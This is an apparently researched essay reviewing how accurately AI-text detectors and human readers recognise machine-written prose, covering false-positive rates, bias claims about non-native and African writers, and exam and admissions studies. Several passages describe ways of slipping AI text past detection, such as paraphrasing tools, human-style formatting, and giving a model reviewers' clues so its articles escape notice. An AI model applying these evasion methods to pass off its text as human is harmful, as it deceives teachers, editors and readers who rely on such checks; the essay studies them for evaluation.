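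Desai and colleagues' prompt has the model list every major feature of the text, with an exact quotation, whether the feature points to a human or an AI, how strongly, and why. The model then weighs the evidence in prose and names the decisive factors. Finally, it gives a verdict and an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the text AI produced. Desai and colleagues counted 0.5 or more as AI. Asking for the observations before the verdict made the models more accurate. On texts where AI had written up human ideas, it raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy in judging who had the ideas by more than 10 percentage points.

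A prompted language model is hard to classify under Meehl's distinction between clinical and mechanical judgment. Its output reads like a clinician's report, with cues of different strengths but no fixed weights, and the procedure isn't strictly mechanical because its verdicts can vary from run to run. But the distinction mattered to Meehl in practice because a rule can be tested on many cases with known answers, and anyone else can then apply it. Desai and colleagues could test a prompted model this way, as others have tested Pangram, whereas few lecturers have a comparable track record to show a committee. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged the prose of one of the 9,687 human documents on which Pangram 4.1 had made no mistakes.

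A prompted model is best classed as a statistical judge with some random variation, as long as someone fixes the model, the prompt and the threshold in advance. A lecturer who asks a chatbot in their own words, doesn't believe the answer and rephrases the question is using clinical judgment, because the lecturer chooses which answer to keep.

A detector's reasons need to be assessed separately from its verdict. In 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, one argument was that a date in the text placed it before language models existed. This is a bad argument when a model has polished the text. When it appeared in explanations for AI prose with human ideas, Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose was 35.4%, compared with 80.3% overall. Desai and colleagues then changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. For Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon, no more than four verdicts changed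 on the prose and no more than four on the ideas. Running the same prompt again changed as many, so the dates had little effect on the verdicts, although they sometimes appeared in the explanations.

An explanation can therefore sound convincing without describing what produced the score. Its quotations are still useful because a reader can check them, for instance by looking up a book that the model labels as invented.

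### Line breaks

A score can also depend on features other than wording. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) tested a simple classifier on ten collections of scientific texts that researchers use to test detectors. The classifier used 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the frequency of commas or line breaks, and no information about which words a text contains. It did well on all ten collections and almost perfectly on some.

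The reason was how people had assembled the collections. Human abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, still had the line breaks from their source files, about every 76 characters. The AI abstracts came straight from a model, mostly as unbroken blocks. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space, but only 2% of the AI ones did. Checking for double spaces separated the human abstracts from the AI ones in that collection with 99% accuracy.

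Voznyuk and Grabovoy then tested whether existing detectors relied on such accidents. They gave AI abstracts the line breaks, spacing and punctuation marks typical of human ones, without changing a word. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the style of the AI texts. For chatgpt-detector-roberta, an older open detector, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of its correct verdicts on the arXiv abstracts, beyond the control's effect. These are shares of a fairly small number, because the detector had originally caught fewer than half of the AI abstracts. Across all the AI abstracts, its score fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. An OpenAI detector built for GPT-2 lost 23% to 35% of its correct verdicts. The scores from RADAR, which its developers had trained against a program that rewrites AI text to escape detection, barely changed on average.

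The older detectors treated broken lines as a sign of human writing, so bad formatting let AI texts through in this test. It rarely led to false accusations, because the detectors didn't treat unbroken text as a sign of AI. Giving human abstracts the AI formatting reversed at most 2% of correct verdicts.

Some detectors can't mistake line breaks for a sign of authorship, because their tokenizers discard them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used the arXiv abstracts to train a network that keeps line breaks. It was nearly perfect on similar abstracts, but on collections without the formatting difference it gave every text the same label. When they cleaned up the formatting before training, it did much better on those collections, though still far from perfectly.

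They didn't test commercial detectors. Emi and Spero had standardized the spacing and quotation marks in their 2024 test set so that detectors couldn't use them as a shortcut. The problem hasn't gone away entirely. Masrour and colleagues recommend giving Pangram plain text or a Word file because extracting text from a PDF may introduce "unintended artifacts", and Las Vergnas notes a similar warning in the documentation for version 4.1.

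### A limit on every judge

Better data can remove accidents like these, but it can't separate two kinds of text that don't differ. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) turns this limit into a formula based on the total variation distance, or TV, between AI texts and human texts. A property such as containing the word "delve" may be more common in AI texts than in human texts. TV is the largest such difference in frequency for any property a text can have. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap.

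"This detector flags it" is also a property of a text. A detector's true positive rate therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so this cap on the gap also caps the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The cap on the gap is more telling for anyone who wants few false accusations:

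| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a judge can catch while flagging 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The argument also applies to human judges. A professor with forty years' experience faces the same limit if judging from the text alone.

Sadasivan and colleagues warned that TV may shrink as language models improve, and gave some evidence from simulations and estimates. Mitchell and colleagues replied that DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models then open to the public. The inequality also lets us calculate a minimum for TV from a detector's measured performance. In Pangram's own tests, version 4 caught 99.66% of AI texts and flagged 0.0041% of human ones, according to The Decoder, which puts TV above 0.99 for texts like those. Three years of better models had evidently not brought ordinary chatbot prose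 close to human prose. TV could be much smaller for a model trained to imitate a particular person, a case Sadasivan and colleagues also raised.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit is less severe when there is more text to judge, because many sentences together can be easy to tell apart even if single sentences are hard. Suppose that a phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, and that this is the only difference. For one sentence, TV is 0.2 and the AUROC can't exceed 0.68. For 25 independent sentences, a judge can check whether more than half have the phrase, which is true of about 85% of AI samples and 15% of human ones. TV is now 0.69, and the limit rises to 0.95. With 101 sentences, the limit is above 0.99.

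The example assumes that every human writer uses the phrase in 40% of sentences, but real writers' habits differ. If one person in fifty uses it in 60% of sentences, as the model does, a longer sample will only make the judge more certain that the model wrote that person's text.

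## How often detectors are right

### The record of 2023

In January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free classifier for AI-written text. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, so it was about three times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one. If AI had written a tenth of a class's essays, humans would have written about three in four of the essays it flagged. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

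Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in the same year, including Turnitin's and OpenAI's, on 54 documents. None reached 80% accuracy. The most common mistake was classifying AI text as human-written, especially after someone had reworded it.

Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors often mistook essays by non-native English speakers for AI-generated text. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors seldom flagged the American essays but flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays on average. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The researchers attributed this to the writers' smaller vocabulary, which makes a text more predictable to a language model. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary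 of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%.

Many detectors in 2023 scored little besides how predictable a text was, while the leading detectors of 2026 learned from millions of human texts and their AI counterparts. GPTZero was one of the seven detectors Liang tested, and its makers have rebuilt it since. People still cite Liang's study as if it described today's detectors. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a post on the blog of Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, opened with the study's 91 essays in August 2026.

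### A ceiling on false accusations

In August 2025 Jabarian and Imas published a much larger test, the one in which Pangram's thresholds differed so much between restaurant reviews and novels. Their 1,992 human passages were 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart of similar length for every passage. The test covered three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, and RoBERTa, an open classifier that OpenAI trained on the output of its 2019 model GPT-2.

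Jabarian and Imas first set each detector's threshold to whatever worked best for each kind of text. The three commercial detectors then made few mistakes, but this overstates their accuracy because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they scored the detectors on. That breaks Meehl's rule about testing on new cases.

Most users also choose a threshold that seems natural, such as 0.5. At 0.5, OriginalityAI missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages but only 3% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. It still scored Opus 4's passages higher than the human ones almost every time, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every genre, but many of those scores were low. Its best threshold for novels was 0.0032, so treating a score of 0.3 as "probably human" would have let through a lot of AI fiction.

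Jabarian and Imas's solution is a policy cap, a ceiling on the false positive rate. As Rajendhran and colleagues did for IdeaLens, an institution sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap. It can then compare how many AI texts each detector misses, even if their scales differ. The ranges below run from the easiest to the hardest genre or model:

| Detector | Human texts flagged, best thresholds | AI texts missed, best thresholds | AI texts missed, cap of 0.5% | AI texts missed, cap of 1% |
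|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero catches nothing at the 0.5% cap on false positives but does very well at 1%, probably because it gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1, and about 14 of the 1,992 human passages were among those at the top. A 0.5% cap allows nine mistakes. If those 14 passages have the same score, any threshold flags all of them or none, so GPTZero can meet the cap only by flagging nothing. A 1% cap allows 19 mistakes, which is enough to include all 14. A university that had compared detectors only at 0.5% would have rejected a good one because of five passages.

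The test is also too small to check very strict caps on the false positive rate. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, but a single flagged passage out of 1,992 is already 0.05%. Pangram flagged no human passages at a threshold of 0.5, but by the rule of three its true false positive rate on such texts could still be as high as 0.15%, or about one in 660.

The AI passages were probably easier to spot than those a careful cheater would submit. The prompt gave a topic and a length and asked for clear, human-like writing. The human Amazon reviews were at a US seventh-grade level by a standard readability formula, while GPT-4.1's were at a first-year college level. The sample passages in the paper's appendix include a polite refusal by Claude Sonnet 4 to make a joke about people with dwarfism, which counts as an AI-generated text but is easy to detect.

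The detectors differed more on two harder tests. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human texts in a genre and GPTZero up to 3.3%, while OriginalityAI did not score some of the passages. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and the model, while OriginalityAI missed up to 21% and Pangram up to 5%.

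### Chatbots catch up

Desai and colleagues published a still larger test in December 2026. They kept 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, academic writing and web text. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model following a fixed prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of the 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Carbon wrongly flagged one. Carbon's likelihood ratio is above 9,000, compared with 3 for OpenAI's 2023 classifier, but Carbon's figure is very rough because it rests on one mistake.

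Results were worse for lightly edited text, where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. The best general-purpose models identified this text as AI about 80% of the time, and ProseLens, a specialised detector, did so 48% of the time. Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on these texts because its makers define AI editing differently.

One of the paper's twelve authors, Bradley Emi, is a founder of Pangram, and another, John Wieting, works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. It would therefore be useful for outsiders to repeat the study, which they could do with the same public collections. The main finding hardly favours Pangram, though, because general-purpose models did as well as its product, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so for $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price.

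General-purpose models improved very fast at recognising AI text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) 94%. Of the 72 models, 61 had a score for general ability, and that score correlated 0.94 with accuracy on this task. The skill seems to have improved along with general ability.

So the choice of chatbot matters a great deal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a current model whose weights are free to download, misjudged the prose of 14% of the fully human documents in the sample. A lecturer who has read that chatbots now match Pangram, and then uses whichever one is free, could wrongly flag innocent students' work more often than with OpenAI's failed classifier.

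Models might also have seen these public collections in training, so Desai and colleagues tested 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. They also tested 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the test. The leading models matched Pangram's labels on 93% to 98% of the articles, and flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram labeled human. These flagged articles could be false positives or AI texts that Pangram missed, because nobody knows for certain who wrote them.

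### Writing from before ChatGPT

Old texts avoid that difficulty, since a flag on something from 2019 is almost certainly a mistake.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the years before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. If the errors were spread at random, GPTZero wrongly flagged about one essay in 600 and Pangram about one in 1,700.

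Both detectors also have a "mixed" label for text that is partly AI. Their false positive rates are low only if a reader ignores this label and, with GPTZero, any "AI" verdict below high confidence. Counting "mixed" as AI use and accepting less confident verdicts multiplied GPTZero's false positives per essay by about ten. Pangram's also rose a lot when "mixed" counted. The tests support "mixed" less than any other label, but a university that forbids every use of AI will be tempted to act on it because it seems to describe a student who used a little help.

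The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of texts checked per person. A student who writes 40 essays over a degree would have about a 6% chance of at least one false flag at GPTZero's rate and 2% at Pangram's, again assuming that errors occur at random. If errors instead cluster on a few people because of how they write, fewer students will get a false flag, but some will get them repeatedly.

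Stray text in a file can change a detector's verdict, which is a risk for anyone who uploads files without checking them. The essays in this study were scanned or converted documents. Isley and colleagues removed leftover formatting codes, page headers and the printed essay questions, left the applicants' own writing unchanged, and ran the detector again. The verdict changed for 1,015 essays, 2.7% of the total, and 865 of those went from AI to not AI.

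These essays are also a good check on memorisation, where a detector recognises an old text because its makers trained it on that same text, labelled "human". Jabarian and Imas used well-known public collections of news, reviews and novels, which quite possibly overlap with Pangram's training data. Admissions essays are kept in a university's private files, so Pangram's low error rate on them is stronger evidence than the same rate on Amazon reviews.

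Hobbyists have run similar tests. VeryFinePrint (2026), who moderates an online community for romance readers, reports in *Scanning for Pangram errors* that Pangram flagged none of the pre-ChatGPT stories it scanned from the fiction site RoyalRoad. In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, Whitcomb (2026) scanned two science fiction novels that he had written years before ChatGPT and never released, and Pangram flagged none of their roughly 70,000 words. This test avoids the memorisation problem but covers only one man's prose.

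VeryFinePrint also mistakes the advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a flagged text is human. That chance depends on what share of the texts are AI-written. On a site where AI wrote 1% of the stories, it would be about 1 in 100.

Web pages are messier than essays. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million pages archived between 2019 and August 2026. They used Open Pangram, a smaller, free relative of the commercial product, and Binoculars for pages in English. They estimated the detectors' false positive rates from the early pages and corrected for them. Their estimate of AI text in 2019 was still between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how well connected a site was to the rest of the web. Hardly anyone was publishing text from language models in 2019, so most of this is probably leftover error, perhaps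 from machine translation and text generated from templates.

Visokay and colleagues also found that a detector's false positive rate varies with the type of site, the language and the length of the text. Open Pangram had a lower rate than Binoculars on government and university sites but a higher one on commercial sites. Binoculars caught only about 15% of AI texts in a test of languages other than English, so the researchers didn't use it on those languages.

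### Who gets the remaining false flags

A false positive rate of 0.1% overall could still be 2% for some group of writers, and Liang's TOEFL essays are the reason to check. Isley and colleagues found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had to submit English test scores, which is reassuring but weak evidence. If the six years had about equal numbers of applicants, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 30 people before ChatGPT and Pangram about 11. With so few cases, a group with twice the usual risk could easily go unnoticed. Applicants to a competitive master's program also tend to write better English than the average person taking the TOEFL.

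Pangram says that version 4 of its detector flagged none of 25,996 human essays in PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of American school essays that includes many by English learners and students with disabilities. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) is suspicious of this result in *Pangram is not an oracle*, arguing that perfect results usually mean a fault in the test, such as test texts leaking into the training data. She also objects that Pangram reports false positives and false negatives on different sets of texts, since a program that called everything human would also have no false positives.

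The second objection was a fair criticism of the advertising, but Jabarian and Imas, and Desai and colleagues, have since measured both rates together. Finding no false positives in 25,996 essays is consistent with Pangram's claims. At the company's reported false positive rate of 0.0041%, we would expect about one mistake in that many essays, with a 34% chance of none. The essays came from a public collection, so Pangram may have trained on them. We also can't infer much from American schoolchildren's essays about the error rate for adults who went to school in Harare or Nairobi.

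Some errors depend on which text people choose to scan. The essayist Freddie deBoer says he never uses AI, but a critic found that Pangram rated a section of about 300 words from one of his old posts as 100% AI. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram rated the whole post, about 5,000 words, as 100% human, and gave the section the same rating when he cut it into smaller pieces. No outsider can confirm that he wrote the post unaided. If he did, the critic's method made the error much more likely, because a post that long contains about 17 sections of that length, and picking the one that sounds most like AI gives the detector up to 17 chances to be wrong.

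### The dispute over African English

In 2026 the argument about bias moved from students to fiction writers. The Nigerian writer Jerry Falade had an offer of more than $2 million for his first crime novel, but his agents withdrew the book, saying they could no longer vouch for how it was written. He denies using AI and says racial bias shaped the response. In October Vauhini Vara questioned in *The Atlantic* whether AI had produced "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African writing. *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that Kundizeza has since been cleared. But an inquiry may clear a writer because it found too little evidence, so this doesn't settle whether Pangram, which had rated the story 100% AI, was wrong.

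The argument that detectors are biased starts with how some people are taught to write. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, Olang' (2025) describes a client who asked him to redo a proposal with "a more human touch". He concedes that his prose shares some features with a chatbot's, such as balanced sentences and frequent transitional phrases, and traces them to his schooling. Timi Olagunju's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*, in the Pan African Review, makes a similar argument about formal, British-influenced English in former colonies. Olagunju's evidence that detectors flag this English as AI comes from Liang's study and a 2024 test in which ZeroGPT rated the Declaration of Independence 97.93% AI.

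This evidence doesn't fit the argument well. The detectors in Liang's study flagged writers with a small vocabulary, and flagged them much less once ChatGPT had made their wording richer. Olang' and Olagunju describe writers with a large vocabulary and polished syntax. Their complaint may well be true of human readers, such as the client who sent back the proposal, even if it isn't true of software.

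According to Whitcomb, the blogger Cremieux, who defends detectors, ran 150 articles from the *Pan African Review* through Pangram. It flagged none of those from before 2024, and the rate rose slightly in 2024 and sharply in 2025 and 2026, too quickly for changes in African schooling to explain. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that the company hadn't trained on the magazine. Pangram also flagged Olagunju's own essay as 100% AI, which could be a correct result or an example of the problem he was complaining about.

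The timing is the strongest argument on this side, and Isley and colleagues used the same reasoning. But the sample is small. Even if all 150 articles were from before 2024 and none were flagged, the false positive rate could still be as high as 2%, which is hundreds of times what Pangram advertises. Testing older articles would also miss newer false positives, if people who read chatbot prose every day have begun to write like it.

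Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, looked at Kundizeza's earlier work. Pangram rated his stories from 2018 and 2021 as fully human and a guest post from 2025 as fully AI. The two older stories are evidence against the idea that his natural style sets off the detector, but two stories are a small sample. Chakrabarty also argues that a racist detector would flag most or all African books, but a detector could be badly biased and flag far fewer. If it wrongly flagged one African novel in 100 and one other novel in 10,000, it would still pass nearly every African book he tried.

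In *AI Writes I Bleed*, published on the Nigerian literary site OlongoAfrica, an anonymous writer describes running their own old prose through AI detectors, expecting them to make mistakes. The writer reports that every passage was rated 100% human, including the clunkiest ones from when they were still learning.

Bender's post is mostly about testing, but she says the larger story is racism with a "veneer of objectivity" from software. No test of Pangram could rule out one form of this, in which the detector is equally accurate for everyone but readers scan Black authors' books more often. Chakrabarty himself notes that the authors in these scandals are of the same race. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one book in 1,000, whoever wrote it, and suspicious readers scan 10,000 books by Black authors and 1,000 by white authors. About ten Black authors and one white author would be falsely accused.

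## Which readers can recognise machine-written text

Critics who run a novel through the AI detector Pangram have usually become suspicious while reading it. Researchers test how well people can recognise AI writing by asking them to sort a mix of unlabelled human and AI texts. Results range from below chance to one mistake in 300 texts, and much of the difference depends on the reader.

### Ordinary readers

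Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested whether people could recognise text from GPT-2. Readers saw the first 16 tokens of a passage, guessed whether a person or a program had written it, then saw twice as much and guessed again, up to 192 tokens. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, were right about half the time even on the longest passages. University students who had first worked through ten examples together were right 71.4% of the time, and the best of them were right 85% of the time or more.

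The students and the programs relied on different signs. When GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 most likely tokens, its prose read smoothly, and the students got 64% right, compared with 88% for a trained classifier. When it could choose any token, it sometimes chose an absurd one, and the students' accuracy rose to 71% while the classifier's fell to 79%. The students mostly caught errors of meaning, such as an article that seemed to place Atlanta in the nation's capital. Newer models make far fewer of these errors, so the skill is now much less useful.

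In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found that untrained readers did no better than chance at recognising text from GPT-3, released in 2020. They gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five texts each, all stories, news articles or recipes. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the AI texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from GPT-3. The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups: written advice, three practice texts with the answers, and practice on pairs of texts. The best of these raised accuracy to 55%. Readers mentioned spelling, grammar and punctuation most often, and the same feature convinced one reader that a person had written the text and another that a machine had.

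People may do badly because the two kinds of text hardly differ, or because they look at the wrong differences. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found evidence for the second explanation. They had 4,600 people judge self-descriptions of the sort found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings, some real and some from language models. Accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Paying people for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each guess whether they were right. But readers agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas. The researchers compared the features that made readers suspicious with the features that actually distinguished the AI profiles:

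| Feature of the profile | What readers took it for | What it actually indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI (23% more likely) |
| Repetition | AI | AI (47% more likely) |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | Human (15% less likely to be AI) |
| Long words, rare pairs of words | AI | Human |
| "I" and "my", family topics | Human | Neither |

A separate group of workers only marked whether each profile was nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive, without guessing who wrote it. A simple rule labeled a profile as AI if at least a third of the workers who saw it had called it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the people who judged authorship directly. This resembles the Hodgkin's disease study, in which pathologists saw the relevant features but a formula made better use of them than they did. The rule had some advantage because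 it pooled two or three people's observations for each profile, and its accuracy was still poor.

Because readers share the same mistakes, it is also easy to select AI text that fools them. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles people would think were human, then used them to pick the AI profiles most likely to pass as human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

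Ordinary readers had not improved by 2026. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged fragments of news and rated the human and AI ones almost identically. Small, freely available models fooled them as well as GPT-4o did. People who said they were familiar with fake news did better. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments, then fell after about 30 as readers tired and called more fragments fake. Since the average participant made only about two judgments, the improvement must come from a small minority who kept going and may have been unusually keen. Live conversation is no easier: *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that people who chatted with a person and an AI could not tell which was which better than chance when the AI had suitable instructions.

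*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent studies of whether people can recognize AI-generated text, images and voices. Readers were clearly better than chance in only 2 of the 24 results for text. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged 66% of a set of stories. In the other, 21 women were warned that their chat partner might be a chatbot, and 85% of their verdicts were right. Without the warning, accuracy was 52%.

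The tally of 2 in 24 makes readers look somewhat worse than they were. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one had judged. By this method, two raters who were right 97% and 99% of the time don't count as clearly better than chance, because the margin of error for two people is so wide. Some of the studies also used old models, including one from March 2026 that tested surgeons on text from ChatGPT-4. Still, most of the text results were between about 50% and 67%, so a better method would show readers doing slightly better than chance in some of the studies where Ramos found no clear difference.

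### Reviewers, lecturers and admissions staff

In *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, Casal and Kessler (2023) tested 72 linguists who review for leading journals in their field. Each read four research abstracts, from a pool of four published ones and four that ChatGPT had written to match. The linguists identified 38.9% correctly. This figure should not be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because they answered on a seven-point scale with "not sure" in the middle, and that answer presumably counted as a failure to identify the text. It is still a poor result for language specialists judging a type of text they read constantly.

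Reviewers in human-computer interaction fared no better. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a test by Hadan and colleagues in which they often misjudged who had written an abstract and did not significantly beat chance. Ramos lists several more tests of people who assess writing as part of their work, or soon will:

| Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts resembling German theses | Caught 57% of AI texts, wrongly flagged 36% of human ones |
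| 60 trainee teachers | Essays in the style of 17-year-olds | 49.9% right |
| 20 oral and facial surgeons | Research manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 54% right |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% right |
| 2 raters for a physical therapy program | Personal statements | 97% and 99% right |

The lecturers Fiedler and Döpke tested were about 1.6 times as likely to flag an AI-written essay as a human-written one. In a set of 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, they would flag 57 of the AI essays and 324 of the human ones. The surgeons' result suggests that more text doesn't help readers who don't know what to look for, although it helps a detector.

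The two physical therapy raters are an exception. They agreed with each other on almost every statement, so they had probably noticed the same thing. The AI statements may have resembled each other, which is easy to see when reading many of them and much harder with only one. Something similar may explain why two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) did well at identifying online survey answers that respondents had got from a chatbot. The researchers attributed this mainly to respondents not trying to hide their chatbot use.

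### Sixty-three exam scripts at Reading

The readers in these tests knew that some of the texts came from AI, but examiners usually don't know this. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The researchers set up accounts for 33 invented students and submitted 63 GPT-4 scripts to five take-home psychology exams. They removed stray reference lists and formatted the essays, but otherwise left the model's answers unchanged. The markers, who did not know about the trial, also had 1,134 scripts from real students, so about one script in 20 came from GPT-4.

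Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, and mentioned AI for only two. All four were sets of short answers. None of the 17 essays, which had a 1,500-word limit, was flagged. On average, the AI scripts scored just over half a degree class higher than the real ones.

The markers were competent, but nobody had asked them to look for AI, the marking systems had no detector, and the scripts were anonymous, so they couldn't compare an answer with the student's earlier work. Standard guidance told them to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the course or cited sources that didn't support the claims. Nearly all of them knew that students might use ChatGPT, and some had put exam questions to it and compared its answers with suspicious scripts.

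The trial therefore measured how often busy markers notice AI text unprompted, rather than how well they can sort texts on request. Unprompted detection is arguably the more useful measure for a university that relies on its markers' vigilance. The trial couldn't measure false positives, because nobody knows how many of the real students had used ChatGPT.

Flagging almost nobody is a sensible policy for markers as inaccurate as the lecturers in Fiedler and Döpke's test. If the Reading markers had performed like those lecturers, and no real student had used AI, they would have caught 36 of the 63 AI scripts but accused about 400 innocent students.

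### Is knowing good writing the relevant skill?

The Reading grades allow a rough estimate of how well a marker could identify AI scripts from quality alone. Only 16% of students scored above the median AI script in their exam. A marker who flagged every script above that median would catch about half of the AI scripts, but would also wrongly flag about 16% of the students, the ones with the highest grades. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 3, the same as that of OpenAI's failed 2023 classifier.

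Micah Oelze applied a version of this rule in calling Orion Newby's essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. An essay that seems too advanced is weak evidence of AI use, and probably weaker when the student has worked with tutors. Ramos notes that assessors in several of the studies preferred the AI texts, including some who were assessing applications to medical school and surgical training.

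Good writing can make readers suspect a student of using AI, but poor writing can also raise suspicion. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In about 4% of the reviews, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, but for books about generative AI it was 13 of 37. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about shallow content and poor presentation. Some seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for generic writing, not necessarily as a literal claim.

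Dibia suggests that a book's subject may lead readers to suspect AI authorship, though books about AI may also contain more AI text. In a few self-published books, several reviewers independently pointed to firmer evidence, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist or chatbot replies left in the text. This evidence is closer to Meehl's broken leg because other readers can check it and don't need literary judgment to see it.

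Years of telling good prose from bad, even with plenty of feedback from colleagues, don't teach a lecturer or editor what a particular model's prose is like. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trusting intuition was practice on the regularities that matter, and in 2023 very few people had such practice with model-written prose.

### Practised readers

By late 2024, some people had spent two years editing chatbot prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired such people through the freelancing site Upwork for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, which reports by far the best result for human readers. Ramos's review doesn't include this study.

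The researchers collected 150 articles, each under about 1,000 words, from eight American publications, including the *New York Times*, *National Geographic* and the Associated Press. A model then wrote a counterpart to each article with the same title and subtitle, for the same publication and at about the same length. The readers got these 300 texts in five batches of 60, half human and half AI, in random order and without titles. For each text, they gave a verdict and a confidence rating, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. They never found out whether they were right. Each batch took a reader six to eight hours.

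Five people with varied backgrounds judged a first batch of articles, in which the AI text came from GPT-4o. Four of them did no better than guessing, catching 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging about 52% of the human ones. These four rarely or never used language models for writing, though one was a writer, one did transcription and editing, and one was an English tutor, copywriter and author. The fourth worked in finance and used chatbots every day, but not to write. The fifth person edited AI text daily and was nearly perfect. The researchers then found four more people like the fifth, and together these five caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones.

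Only the five continued, and the later batches were harder:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** wrote the AI articles in the second batch, to check whether the readers had learned only ChatGPT's habits.
- **GPT-4o with paraphrasing** supplied the third. The model rewrote its own articles sentence by sentence and used the names of people from the human versions.
- **o1-pro**, a reasoning model that OpenAI released while the study was under way, wrote the fourth.
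- **o1-pro with "humanizing"** wrote the fifth. The researchers paid the readers $45 each for a list of their clues and compiled these into a guide. They gave o1-pro the guide and told it to write articles that someone using it would not catch.

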